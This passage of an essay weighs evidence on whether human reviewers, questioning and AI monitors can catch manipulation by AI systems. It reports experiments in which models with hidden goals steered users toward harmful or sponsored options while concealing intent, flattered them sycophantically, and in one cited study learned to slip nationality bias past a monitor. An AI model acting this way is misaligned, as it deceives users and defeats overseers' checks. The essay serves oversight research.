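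Professional experience made little difference either. The experiments included 2,842 people whose work exposes them to lies, including police officers, judges, customs officials, psychiatrists and auditors. In 20 direct comparisons on the same statements, these professionals did no better than other people. Across the whole literature they scored about one percentage point higher, but the advantage disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the experiments. The professionals also believed speakers somewhat less often, 52% of the time against 56%. Pessimists expect roughly the same to happen to reviewers, but the difference in scepticism was too small to be sure of in the direct comparisons.

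### Weak cues and rare wizards

Lies may be hard to detect because liars behave much like people telling the truth. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 features of speech and behaviour differ between the two groups. Liars were a little less forthcoming, told less convincing stories and seemed more tense. Many of the other features had little or no connection with lying, including averted gaze, which people everywhere associate with it. For the typical cue, the difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, which means that the results for liars and truth-tellers would overlap by about 96% if both followed bell curves.

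A judge could also fail by relying on the wrong cues, as the untrained readers of AI text did when they took readability as a sign of a human author. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared this explanation with the possibility that the cues are weak, and favoured the second. People give poor reasons when they explain how they spot liars. The impressions that actually drive their judgements are mostly the right ones, but they contain little information about whether someone is lying.

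Training can do much more for people who misread informative evidence than for people who already read weak evidence roughly correctly. The Czech readers of AI text, who started out about as badly as people trying to detect lies, improved with feedback because the text held plenty of information that they had been misreading. It is not obvious whether reviewers of manipulative outputs are misreading useful cues or have few cues to read. An AI system doesn't get nervous and can easily invent a detailed story, so the better cues to human lying may well be missing. Optimists can still hope that faint cues add up over many conversations.

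If a few people could nevertheless detect lies very well, reviewers might learn from them, as trainee nurses learned from the neonatal experts. The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman believed they had found such people. *The Wizards of Deception Detection* (2004) reported that they had screened some 12,000 people with short video tests and identified 29 "wizards" who scored exceptionally well on more than one. *On Lie Detection "Wizards"* (Bond and Uysal, 2007) replied that all 29 could have scored that well by chance.

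Luck could produce more wizards than O'Sullivan and Ekman found. As a rough calculation, suppose 12,000 people, each right 54% of the time, take a ten-item test. About 240 of them will get nine or ten right by luck. If those 240 take two more such tests, about 40 will get at least eight right on one or both.

O'Sullivan answered that Bond and Uysal had misdescribed the selection procedure, and that experts from the same profession tended to make the same mistakes, which guessing would not produce. The point is reasonable, but evidence from larger samples counts against it. *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), a later analysis by the two psychologists who compiled the 206 reports, covers 247 groups of judges and finds that people hardly differ in their ability to detect lies once measurement error is removed. The best scores were no better than luck would produce. People differed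 much more in how readily they believed others. By contrast, the five readers who could recognise AI text kept up their performance as a group over four further batches of articles, whereas a run of luck would have ended.

### Why mistakes stay hidden

Even if the cues were stronger, people would struggle to learn them from daily life. Bond and DePaulo note that when researchers ask people how they discovered a lie, people rarely mention anything the liar did at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. By then they have probably forgotten how the liar phrased things, so they learn that they were deceived, and perhaps whom not to trust, but not what they should have noticed.

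Those are also the lies that eventually failed. Targets don't discover successful manipulation, so the cases people hear about are a biased sample. Suppose a reviewer catches 47 out of 100 manipulative outputs, the rate at which the judges caught lies, and later hears about one in ten of the rest. She would know of 47 successes and about five failures. She could honestly conclude from her records that she catches 90% of manipulation, and more years in the job would make her more confident in that figure.

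According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, published in 2014, people normally presume that what others tell them is honest, and often it doesn't occur to them that it might be a lie. This presumption leaves them vulnerable to the occasional deceiver, but it makes communication efficient and is usually correct, because most communication is honest. If one statement in twenty is a lie, someone who believes everything will be right 95% of the time.

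People stop presuming honesty when something makes them suspicious. They may see a motive for lying, hear a story that contradicts itself or known facts, receive a warning from a third party, or dislike the speaker's manner. If the trigger is strong enough, they weigh the evidence, and they conclude that they heard a lie only if that evidence passes a second threshold. Manner is a poor trigger because it has little to do with honesty. Levine attributes the few percentage points by which people beat chance mainly to a small number of liars who give themselves away, while most lies leave observers guessing.

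Levine's theory concerns people talking to people, but it might plausibly extend to reviewers. Most of what they read is innocent, so approving an output nearly always turns out to be right, or at least draws no complaints. Unlike ordinary listeners, reviewers have been told to be suspicious, which removes the default assumption of honesty but does not tell them which outputs to suspect. Levine is not pessimistic about lie detection in general, but the improvements his theory points to depend more on context, evidence and well-chosen questions than on observing a liar's manner more closely.

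### What people notice when an AI steers them

Evidence about human lies is of limited use in answering a question about AI. There is now a fair amount of direct evidence that people miss hidden influence from AI systems, and the details of what they missed are more informative than the headline figures.

The experiment by Sabour and colleagues on purchases and personal troubles gave participants four options in each scenario, one good and three harmful in different ways. Participants rated the options, talked with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All the advisers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version was set up to help. Another had a hidden objective and was told it would earn 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological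 literature. Afterwards, participants described their impressions in their own words.

| | Neutral adviser | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, purchases | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, purchases | 0% | 13% | 29% |
| Switched to a harmful option, personal troubles | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, personal troubles | 3% | 8% | 10% |

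(The paper is inconsistent about the first row: its abstract puts the neutral adviser's figure at 36%.)

The tactics roughly doubled the share of shoppers who mentioned a hidden motive but did not lead more of them to switch. An adviser that simply pursued its objective was just as effective and attracted less suspicion. This weakens the case for training reviewers to recognize a list of named tactics. For the personal troubles, the differences in suspicion between the three advisers were small enough to be due to chance.

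But nobody asked participants whether the adviser had a hidden motive, and none of the shoppers with the neutral adviser suggested one (the zero in the table). Those who did suggest one were therefore probably responding to something real. As in the physicians' trial, though, unprompted remarks don't give a hit rate.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did ask, in a larger study called *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles, a fifth of which they had secretly and randomly marked as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked with one of five AI models that were among the most capable in early 2026. Of the participants whose model had instructions to promote sponsored books, 61% chose one, compared with 22% of those using the search page.

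Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or steering, and those who said yes had to identify the favoured books. Only 22% of those whose model had openly promoted sponsored books reported any bias. When the model also had instructions to hide its intent, the share fell to 15%, though 41% of participants still chose a sponsored book. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

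These numbers are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. In another group, the model listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and the published figures imply that about 10% of that group reported bias. Treating those reports as false alarms gives a d' of about 0.5 for open promotion and 0.25 for concealed promotion. This calculation is rough because listing sponsored books first is itself a mild form of steering, but the d' for concealed promotion is very close to the one for human lies.

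The people who noticed, however, did better than guessing. Of the books they named, 80% were sponsored when the model promoted them openly, and 68% when it hid its intent. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people mostly failed to notice that anything was going on, but that those who did notice could usually work out what the model was promoting. The AI's influence in these conversations therefore left traces that a reader could detect, though one added instruction to hide its intent was enough to make them harder to detect.

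People can also notice what an answer contains without recognising its purpose. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked products into its replies, and told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants used it for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled advertisements, and some saw advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link beneath the reply. Conversations with the advertising versions contained almost eight product placements on average.

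Between 67% and 88% of the participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer thought of them as advertising. One said it felt as if the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". About half of those who had the "Sponsored" link did not notice it. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, participants rated the version with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the version with none. A few people with more experience of chatbots recognised the advertising at once, and one said it was obvious "because most LLMs do not do that". Tang and colleagues don't report how many people did so, which makes this evidence anecdotal. Optimists hope to teach this sort of recognition, but it depends on most chatbots not carrying advertisements.

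### When the influence is agreeable

Sycophancy may be even harder to notice than a sales pitch, because it tells people what they want to hear. It is a borderline case of manipulation, since it need not serve a hidden goal. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed the model to treat their conduct either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

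Participants who got the flattering version were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and rated its answers more highly. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". In another of their experiments, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

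In an earlier version of the paper under the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), about 7% of participants' written reflections on the sycophantic model mentioned objectivity, compared with 8% for the disapproving one. The difference was not significant. So participants did not see the sycophantic model as especially objective, but they also failed to see it as less objective than the disapproving model, and both models had their verdicts fixed in advance. The experiment had no impartial model to compare with either of them.

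People sometimes notice a difference between chatbots but misunderstand its cause. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic, and the vast majority could not tell the two response styles apart. Interviews showed that many had noticed a difference but attributed it to their own prompting. In the user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants noticed candour and disliked it, giving an objective chatbot an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. They did not rate the ordinary baseline version significantly differently from the sycophantic ones.

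### Strangers, low stakes and untrained users

Critics of the research on lies have long complained that it uses strangers, trivial lies and judges who only sit and watch. Bond and DePaulo reply that researchers have also studied murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies told during criminal interrogations, and that accuracy stays within a few points of 50%. Familiarity with the speaker helps only a little. In direct comparisons, judges who had already seen or heard the speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. A reviewer who reads one model's outputs every day would be far more familiar with it than those judges were with the speakers, so familiarity may help reviewers more than this result suggests.

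Bond and DePaulo also acknowledge that the judges had to decide on the spot, with no chance to look for more evidence and usually no knowledge of the speaker's motives. The experiments therefore test hunches fairly, but they are poor evidence of how well a reviewer would do if they knew what the system's operator was selling, could check the system's claims, or could question it further.

People may also know more than they are willing to say, though the evidence for unconscious lie detection is disputed. ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) suggest that people register lies accurately without being aware of it, and that the knowledge becomes conscious when being deceived would harm them more than showing distrust would. This would be encouraging for reviewers, who are paid to distrust a machine and offend nobody by doing so. But Levine and Bond (2014), responding to an earlier experiment in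 this line of work, argued that indirect measures of lie detection lead to the same conclusion as direct ones. Politeness is also unlikely to explain the responses in the bookshop experiment, where more than three quarters of participants said they had noticed no bias even when the researchers asked about it directly after the conversation.

The best reply to the pessimists is that the AI studies, like the physicians' trial, tested untrained people who were busy with another task and mostly had no reason to look for manipulation. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that warning them may not be enough to protect them. The police officers, judges and auditors in this research most resemble experienced reviewers, but in their years of practice they seldom learned for certain who had lied to them. Their results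 are strong evidence that experience alone won't produce a good reviewer, but much weaker evidence about people who practise on thousands of cases and learn the right answer each time.

Pessimists can answer that a trainer can label only manipulation that somebody knew how to produce or managed to catch. The manipulation that matters most might be a kind nobody has yet recognised, particularly if training AI systems on human approval favours whatever people fail to notice. Reviewers could then score very well on the training examples and still miss the cases those examples were meant to prepare them for.

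## The case for human judgement supported by questioning and tools

On the third view, a reviewer who feels that something is off should investigate further, and the verdict should come from checks that don't depend on that feeling. The hunch then only has to beat chance at picking out what to investigate. This is a much lower standard than the one optimists and pessimists about reviewers apply, since both picture someone who reads an output and gives a verdict.

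Experts in other fields already work like this. Kahneman and Klein describe physicians who sense that a case fits no familiar category and then search deliberately for the diagnosis. The fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of only one plan, but they imagined carrying it out before acting, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw it failing. A reviewer who suspects manipulation may also be able to identify what the AI is promoting. In the bookshop experiment, the few people who noticed that the AI was steering them could usually name the books it was pushing.

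But most people in that experiment never became suspicious, so reviewers who investigate only when they suspect something will often not investigate. The third view therefore also needs ways of choosing outputs to check that don't rely on anyone's suspicion.

### Where a fixed rule beats a person

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those from simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, but were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 2000 review by Grove and colleagues of 136 such studies. The formulas did better in 63 of them and the professionals in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

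Kahneman and Klein don't think the professionals were missing strong cues that the formulas used. People usually find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and quick feedback. Formulas have the advantage when the cues are weak, because statistical analysis is better at finding such cues and a formula applies them in the same way every time. People who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. (Formulas also win in very predictable settings, where a person's attention occasionally lapses.)

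If the pessimists are right that manipulation leaves only faint signs, that is a reason to use a rule. Kahneman and Klein give the example of personal loans, where few borrowers default and the warning signs are weak. Algorithms have largely replaced loan officers, and decisions are now faster and fairer.

A lender can check an algorithm's predictions, though, because it eventually finds out who defaulted. Kahneman and Klein say that building an algorithm requires a trustworthy list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, a benefit worth the cost, and conditions that won't soon make the algorithm obsolete. Two of these requirements are hard to meet for manipulation by AI systems, because outside experiments there is rarely a reliable record of which outputs were manipulative, and companies keep replacing the models.

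### A statistical copy of the reviewer

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found a partial solution to the problem of missing outcomes. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each of 861 patients seemed from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Goldberg then checked both against the diagnoses, and 86% of the equations were more accurate than the psychologists whose ratings they predicted. When the equations were fitted to only a tenth of the cases and tested on the rest, they were still more accurate 72% of the time.

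An equation can beat the person it copies because it has no bad days. Leaving out one small term, the relation is:

judge's accuracy ≈ G × Rₑ × Rₛ

equation's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Accuracy here is a correlation with the truth, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. G measures how well the judge's weighting of the cues agrees with the best weighting, Rₑ how well the best weighting predicts the truth, and Rₛ how closely the judge's ratings follow any fixed weighting. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, and multiplying them gives the equation's accuracy, 0.31. Multiplying that by Rₛ, which was 0.77, gives 0.24 for the psychologist. Adding the omitted term, for skill that no simple weighting captures, raises the psychologist's accuracy to about 0.28.

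An organisation could copy an experienced reviewer's judgement in the same way. The reviewer would rate several hundred outputs for suspiciousness, and other staff would record features of each one, such as whether it mentions any drawbacks or appeals to the user's fears. Staff could then fit an equation that predicts the ratings from these features and use it to score every output, without needing to know which ones were really manipulative.

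This would be a new use of Goldberg's method, and it might work less well. The psychologists had only the 11 scores, so the equations used the same evidence, but a reviewer's hunch might come from something that nobody recorded. The equation would also copy the reviewer's mistakes. An equation fitted to Annotator 3, the proofreader who took o1-pro's slang for a sign of a human writer, would have mistaken the same articles for human writing even more consistently.

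### Several reviewers instead of one

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists helped more than modelling them one by one.

| Who or what judged the 861 patients | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical equation copied from a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best possible weighting of the 11 scores | 0.46 |

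The best psychologist beat the panel, but Goldberg found no reliable way to identify that person without checking their judgements against the diagnoses. Agreeing with the rest of the group, for instance, did not reliably indicate accuracy. An organisation that can't tell which of its reviewers are good therefore has a reason to use several.

A panel helps more when its members make different mistakes. As a rough calculation, suppose each reviewer has a sensitivity (d') of 0.25, about what people achieve when detecting lies. If their errors are unrelated, averaging five reviewers' suspicion ratings gives a d' of 0.56, and averaging 20 would match Ruth, the hypothetical reviewer with a d' of 1.10. If their errors correlate at 0.5, five reviewers reach only 0.32, and adding more cannot raise the d' above about 0.35.

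Reviewers of the same transcript could easily make the same errors, since they have all read the same one-sided argument. They should at least write down their ratings before talking to each other. It might also help to give them different evidence, so that one person reads the whole conversation while another sees only the user's situation and the system's final advice. The drawback is that several people must handle every case, which Goldberg called extremely inefficient.

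### Questions that produce evidence

In most lie detection studies, people watch or read, and Levine thinks this is why they do so badly. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, tested what happens when an expert can ask questions. As Jarrett (2014) describes in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, students took a hard quiz for cash prizes, each with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The experimenter then left the room, giving them a chance to look at the answer sheet. Four of the 33 students in the first experiment did.

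An expert interrogator interviewed each student for about four minutes, asking, among other things, how the student had known the answers, how someone might have cheated, and what the partner was likely to say in the next interview. All four cheaters confessed, nobody confessed falsely, and the interrogator judged all 33 students correctly. In a second experiment, five US federal agents judged whether anyone had cheated and were right in 97.8% of 89 interviews. Untrained students who watched recordings of some of these interviews were right 93.6% of the time, so the agents' questions must have accounted for much of their accuracy. If the same is true of AI systems, one good questioner could produce transcripts that ordinary reviewers can judge.

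The scores are less impressive than they look. Anyone who assumed that all 33 students in the first experiment were honest would have been right 88% of the time. In the second, 34 of the 40 cases of cheating ended in a confession, which takes little skill to believe. Only the other six tested whether the agents could catch cheating that nobody admitted. The agents made two mistakes in all 89 interviews, so they caught at least four of the six, but six is a very small sample.

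Asking just any question achieves little, according to *Active Deception Detection* (Levine, 2014), and the wrong questions can do harm. In *Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014), accuracy ranged from 32% to 73% depending on the questions asked, and some questions misled federal investigators but not students.

Holding back evidence does seem to help. In *New Approaches in Deception Detection II. Active Interviewing Strategies and Contextual Information*, Masip and Herrero describe a suspect whose fingerprints the police have found in a murder victim's flat. If they tell him at once, he can say that he knew the victim and sometimes visited. If they ask about his movements first, he may deny ever having been there, and the fingerprints then contradict him. Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) puts accuracy at up to 77% for expert questioning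 and 85% when the questioner withholds evidence.

People don't always notice what good questions reveal. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* cites a pooled analysis in which questions designed to make lying harder, including ones the suspect had not expected, raised accuracy from 56% to 71%. When Levine and others separated the human judges from statistical classifications of the transcripts, the humans were right 62% of the time and the classifications 78%. This matches Meehl's finding and suggests that questioning and fixed rules would work better together than either alone.

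### Which questions suit an AI system

Some interview methods depend on the suspect being human. The interrogator in the quiz experiment threatened students with an investigation if they had meant to sabotage the study, and suggested that cheating for the money wouldn't be so bad. Other interviewers ask for a story in reverse order, which is meant to overload a liar's mind. In one experiment that Masip and Herrero describe, this method raised police officers' accuracy in detecting lies from 46% to 58%. There is no obvious reason why a language model would feel threatened or overloaded in these ways.

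Asking the system whether it was manipulative is not a good test either. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that the question "did you just lie to me" works extremely well on models that researchers have trained to lie, because those models do little to hide it. They don't expect it to work on more capable systems. A sycophantic system may also confess to manipulation that it didn't commit. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, a 2024 review, found that accusatory questioning of people roughly triples the odds of a false confession compared with direct questioning.

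Asking the system for the opposite case is more useful. If it recommended one treatment, the reviewer can ask for the best argument for another and check whether it includes important facts the first answer left out. This helps reveal selective omission, which checking each stated fact would not. A system with a hidden goal might deliberately argue the opposite case weakly, so it is worth making the same request to a different company's model.

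Reviewers also need to check claims outside the conversation. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) advises interviewers to investigate before the interview and to ask questions whose answers they can verify. A reviewer could look up the drawbacks of a contract, then ask the system about them without revealing what she knows. A false answer doesn't prove manipulation, since models also make ordinary errors, but it is firmer evidence than a suspicious tone. In the Pakistani trial, checking the patient's file would have shown that the muscle test was invented.

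Unlike a detective questioning a suspect, a reviewer can also repeat the same conversation with an AI system many times, changing one detail each time, without the system remembering the earlier versions. Smith and colleagues recommend such comparisons for working out why a model behaves as it does. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. To learn whether the dog is trying to fool its owner or has simply learned that whining opens doors, one has to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical.

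A reviewer should compare conversations that differ only in what the user stands to lose or what the operator stands to gain. Suppose a system recommends the longer contract in 35 of 50 conversations where the customer mentions a fear of standing out, but in only 20 of 50 otherwise identical conversations that leave it out. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, and the fear is no reason to want a longer contract. The reviewer would still have to find out whether the system was exploiting the fear or clumsily trying to reassure people. Repeating the test without the operator's commission would help. The conversations also have to look real. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the prompts in a well-known honesty test, it often named an AI safety researcher.

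Questioning also gives the system more chances to persuade the questioner, so an organisation could have one person ask the questions and another, who sees only the results of the checks, make the decision.

Reviewers can question themselves as well. Kahneman and Klein both recommend Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and takes two minutes to write down why. People think of more criticisms when they are told the bad outcome is certain. Before approving an important output, a reviewer could imagine learning a month later that it was manipulative, and write down how the manipulation had worked.

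### AI models as second readers

Few organisations could afford to have people do all this for every output, but an AI model could read everything and pass the doubtful cases to them. The best recent evidence for such a second reader comes from detecting AI-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (November 2026) gave leading models one text at a time and plain instructions, with no tools or examples. Across about 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, as did Pangram 4.1, a current version of the commercial detector that had matched the best human readers. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none.

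This ability is recent. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o from 2024 correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Judging 1,000 documents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs only about $27. The output also includes explanations for the verdicts, and the instructions required an exact quotation to support each observation, which a human reviewer can check.

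As with human readers, a model's skill at recognising AI prose doesn't show that it can spot manipulation, because an AI's style can be the same in manipulative and honest answers. Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could tell who had come up with a text's ideas, as distinct from its wording, and the best models did well. This is somewhat closer to what a reviewer needs, but it still concerns where a text came from. The result does show that models can go from close to guessing at a task in 2024 to nearly solving it two years later, so it would be rash to assume that they will stay bad at detecting manipulation.

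A clear explanation can also be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because a date in it predated language models. When it used this argument on texts that an AI had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy on the prose dropped from 80% to 35%. A hurried reviewer might well find the argument convincing.

A second reader may also miss what it is meant to catch. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, and the monitor didn't catch it. If an organisation uses the same model to write and to review, the two copies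 might also share blind spots, so using a reviewer from another company would be a sensible precaution.

The assistant could itself manipulate the reviewer. The analysts who adopted whichever option their coding agent argued for were also relying on an AI assistant, and all its arguments were honest. Requiring quotations limits what an assistant can invent, but the reviewer still can't see what it left out.

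Even a good and honest assistant may make a reviewer less careful. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, which researchers call automation bias. A reviewer who has just read "no concerns found" will probably read the output less closely. Recording a rating before seeing the assistant's verdict would protect against that, and reviewers could then look more closely at the outputs where the two disagree. This doesn't work if the assistant also decides which outputs people see, because they would never see the problematic outputs it missed. Reviewers would then need a random sample of the outputs it passed.

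### Testing a detector when nobody knows the truth

Testing whether any of these tools work requires outputs that are known to be manipulative or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody has good enough examples of the most worrying kind of deception, strategic deception, in which a system acts because of the effect this will have on someone's beliefs, as a poker player does when bluffing. An opossum that plays dead also misleads others, but by reflex. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, so a detector that catches it might not catch strategic deception.

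Role-play makes it harder to judge whether a model is being dishonest. In one prompt from the honesty test, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him they were, adding stage directions about its ramrod posture and unwavering expression. The test counts this as dishonest, but a novelist who writes a lying character isn't deceiving the reader. Sometimes the model may also believe what it says. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to convince otherwise.

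They consider several ways round the problem, including planting a goal or belief in a model by further training, and find none of them sufficient. One is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and to label an output deceptive if that reasoning contains a plan to deceive. They accept such labels as sound for current models, but a detector tested only on these cases may have learned to recognise stated plans, and would then miss a system that kept its plans out of its written reasoning. The same difficulty affects probes, which are classifiers that look for deception in a model's internal activity instead of its text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) favours detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception, but each would still need labelled examples of the kind it targets.

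Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently show that detectors work, though they accept that detectors might. They say an organisation needs that evidence before it takes a costly step, such as withdrawing a system, based on a detector's output alone.

Manipulation is in some ways easier to label than strategic deception, because under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition a trainer can label an output without settling what the model believed or intended. Smith and colleagues themselves say that developers can readily measure sycophancy from behaviour. The physicians who followed harmful advice were just as misled whether or not the model was playing a role, so a model instructed to steer people is a fair test for a tool meant to catch instructed steering, such as a seller's hidden sales goal.

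Test examples are a poorer test for a system that deliberately hides a goal of its own, because such a system might write quite differently. Human intuition has the same problem, since people would have to practise on the same doubtful examples. With such a system, a reviewer can still look up a claim, or rerun a conversation with one detail changed, and learn something about that particular output, even though nobody knows how accurate the reviewer or the tools are in general.

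## Do manipulative outputs carry signs that a reader can learn?

Practice can build sound intuition only if the material contains signs a reader can recognise. Human lies contain very few, but AI systems write differently from people, and their outputs may contain more. The largest direct test is a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues of nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

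In each country, one experiment dealt with public policy, one with investment and one with food supplements. Participants rated their view on a question, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public places, from 0 to 100. They learned more about the question and rated their view again. They could then act on their view, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

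All participants got one-sided information. About a third read it on cards. The rest talked for at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. For half of these people, the model was also instructed to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, it was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

A second AI model then searched the public policy conversations for eight tactics, which the paper calls "manipulative cues". At least one of them appeared in 30.3% of the first model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal.

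| Public policy experiments | Information cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a tactic | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| People who moved further towards the side they already favoured | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| People who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| People who signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| People who donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Both versions of the model moved people's opinions more than the cards did and got more of them to sign, though the differences in donations could be due to chance. The two versions did not differ significantly on any measure, even though one used the tactics more than three times as often. Participants also barely perceived a difference between them. When asked whether the chatbot had been balanced and objective, they gave the version with only a hidden goal an average of 3.70 out of 5 and the version with instructions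 to manipulate 3.50.

The other subjects complicate this. With food supplements, 55% of people switched their preference when the model was told to manipulate them, compared with 41% when it was given only the goal and 46% with the cards. It is unclear whether the tactics caused the difference, because nobody counted them in those conversations and the goal-only instructions are the only ones described as forbidding deception.

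These figures also leave out honest conversations, which a reviewer would need for comparison. Akbulut and colleagues supplied some by having the model talk with other AI models playing the participants. The tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal, and 1.9% when it was instructed to help the person decide. A reviewer who flagged every reply containing a tactic would have a d' of about 1.3 against the model with only a hidden goal, slightly better than Ruth, the hypothetical reviewer whose d' was 1.10.

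So reviewers have something to learn, but this ideal reviewer would still miss 78% of the replies from the model with only a hidden goal. The tactics were also rarer in conversations with real people. At a rate of 8.8%, a hundred conversations of five replies each would contain about 44 replies with a tactic, so at least 56 conversations would contain none.

### Tactics that show and tactics that work

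Akbulut and colleagues also examined which tactics went with success.

| Tactic | What it involves | Link with people moving the model's way |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating or inventing dangers | Negative |
| Appeal to guilt | Making people feel they have done wrong | Negative |
| Othering and maligning | Blaming or disparaging an out-group | Positive |
| Doubt in environment | Questioning what other people, institutions or the news say | Positive |
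| Doubt in perception | Questioning the person's own memory or abilities | None described |
| False promises | Offering rewards that are very unlikely to come | None described |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing people to do as others do | None described |
| False urgency or scarcity | Inventing a deadline or a shortage | None described |

The analysis left out any tactic with 150 or fewer instances, which may be why the paper describes no link for the last four.

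Most people would probably look for appeals to fear and guilt first. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's public summary of the study, illustrates manipulation by contrasting a model that gives facts about a health decision with one that uses fear. A reviewer guided by this contrast would watch for a tactic that was associated with failure. Questioning a news report, one of the tactics associated with success, is also harder to judge because it is good advice if the report is wrong. In the conversations between AI models, it was relatively prominent among the few tactics that appeared in honest replies.

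These links are tentative. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they filtered the data. The model may also have appealed to fear because a person was already resisting, in which case these appeals would be associated with failure without causing it.

Other evidence suggests that some tactics a reader can see, such as flattery, do work. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with advisers who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. When an AI adviser flattered the person, its odds of success were about 1.5 times as high. When it appealed to authority, they were roughly half as high, and when it acknowledged the person's point of view, they were lower still. Flattery in the adviser's first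 message predicted success even after allowing for how the person had opened the conversation, but these findings are also correlations.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (*The Hidden Puppet Master*, 2026) tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation track its effects. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as about money, careers or loneliness. Some versions of the model had a hidden incentive, which was either harmful (such as making the user dependent on it or getting them to share more data) or benign. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation. A harmful incentive doubled the odds that their belief would shift in the harmful direction.

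Shen and colleagues then gave every conversation nine scores, using prompts from several earlier methods for detecting manipulation. Eight of the scores had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs had moved, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, had a correlation of 0.14. These results do not show that the methods fail to detect manipulation, because people change their minds in honest conversations too.

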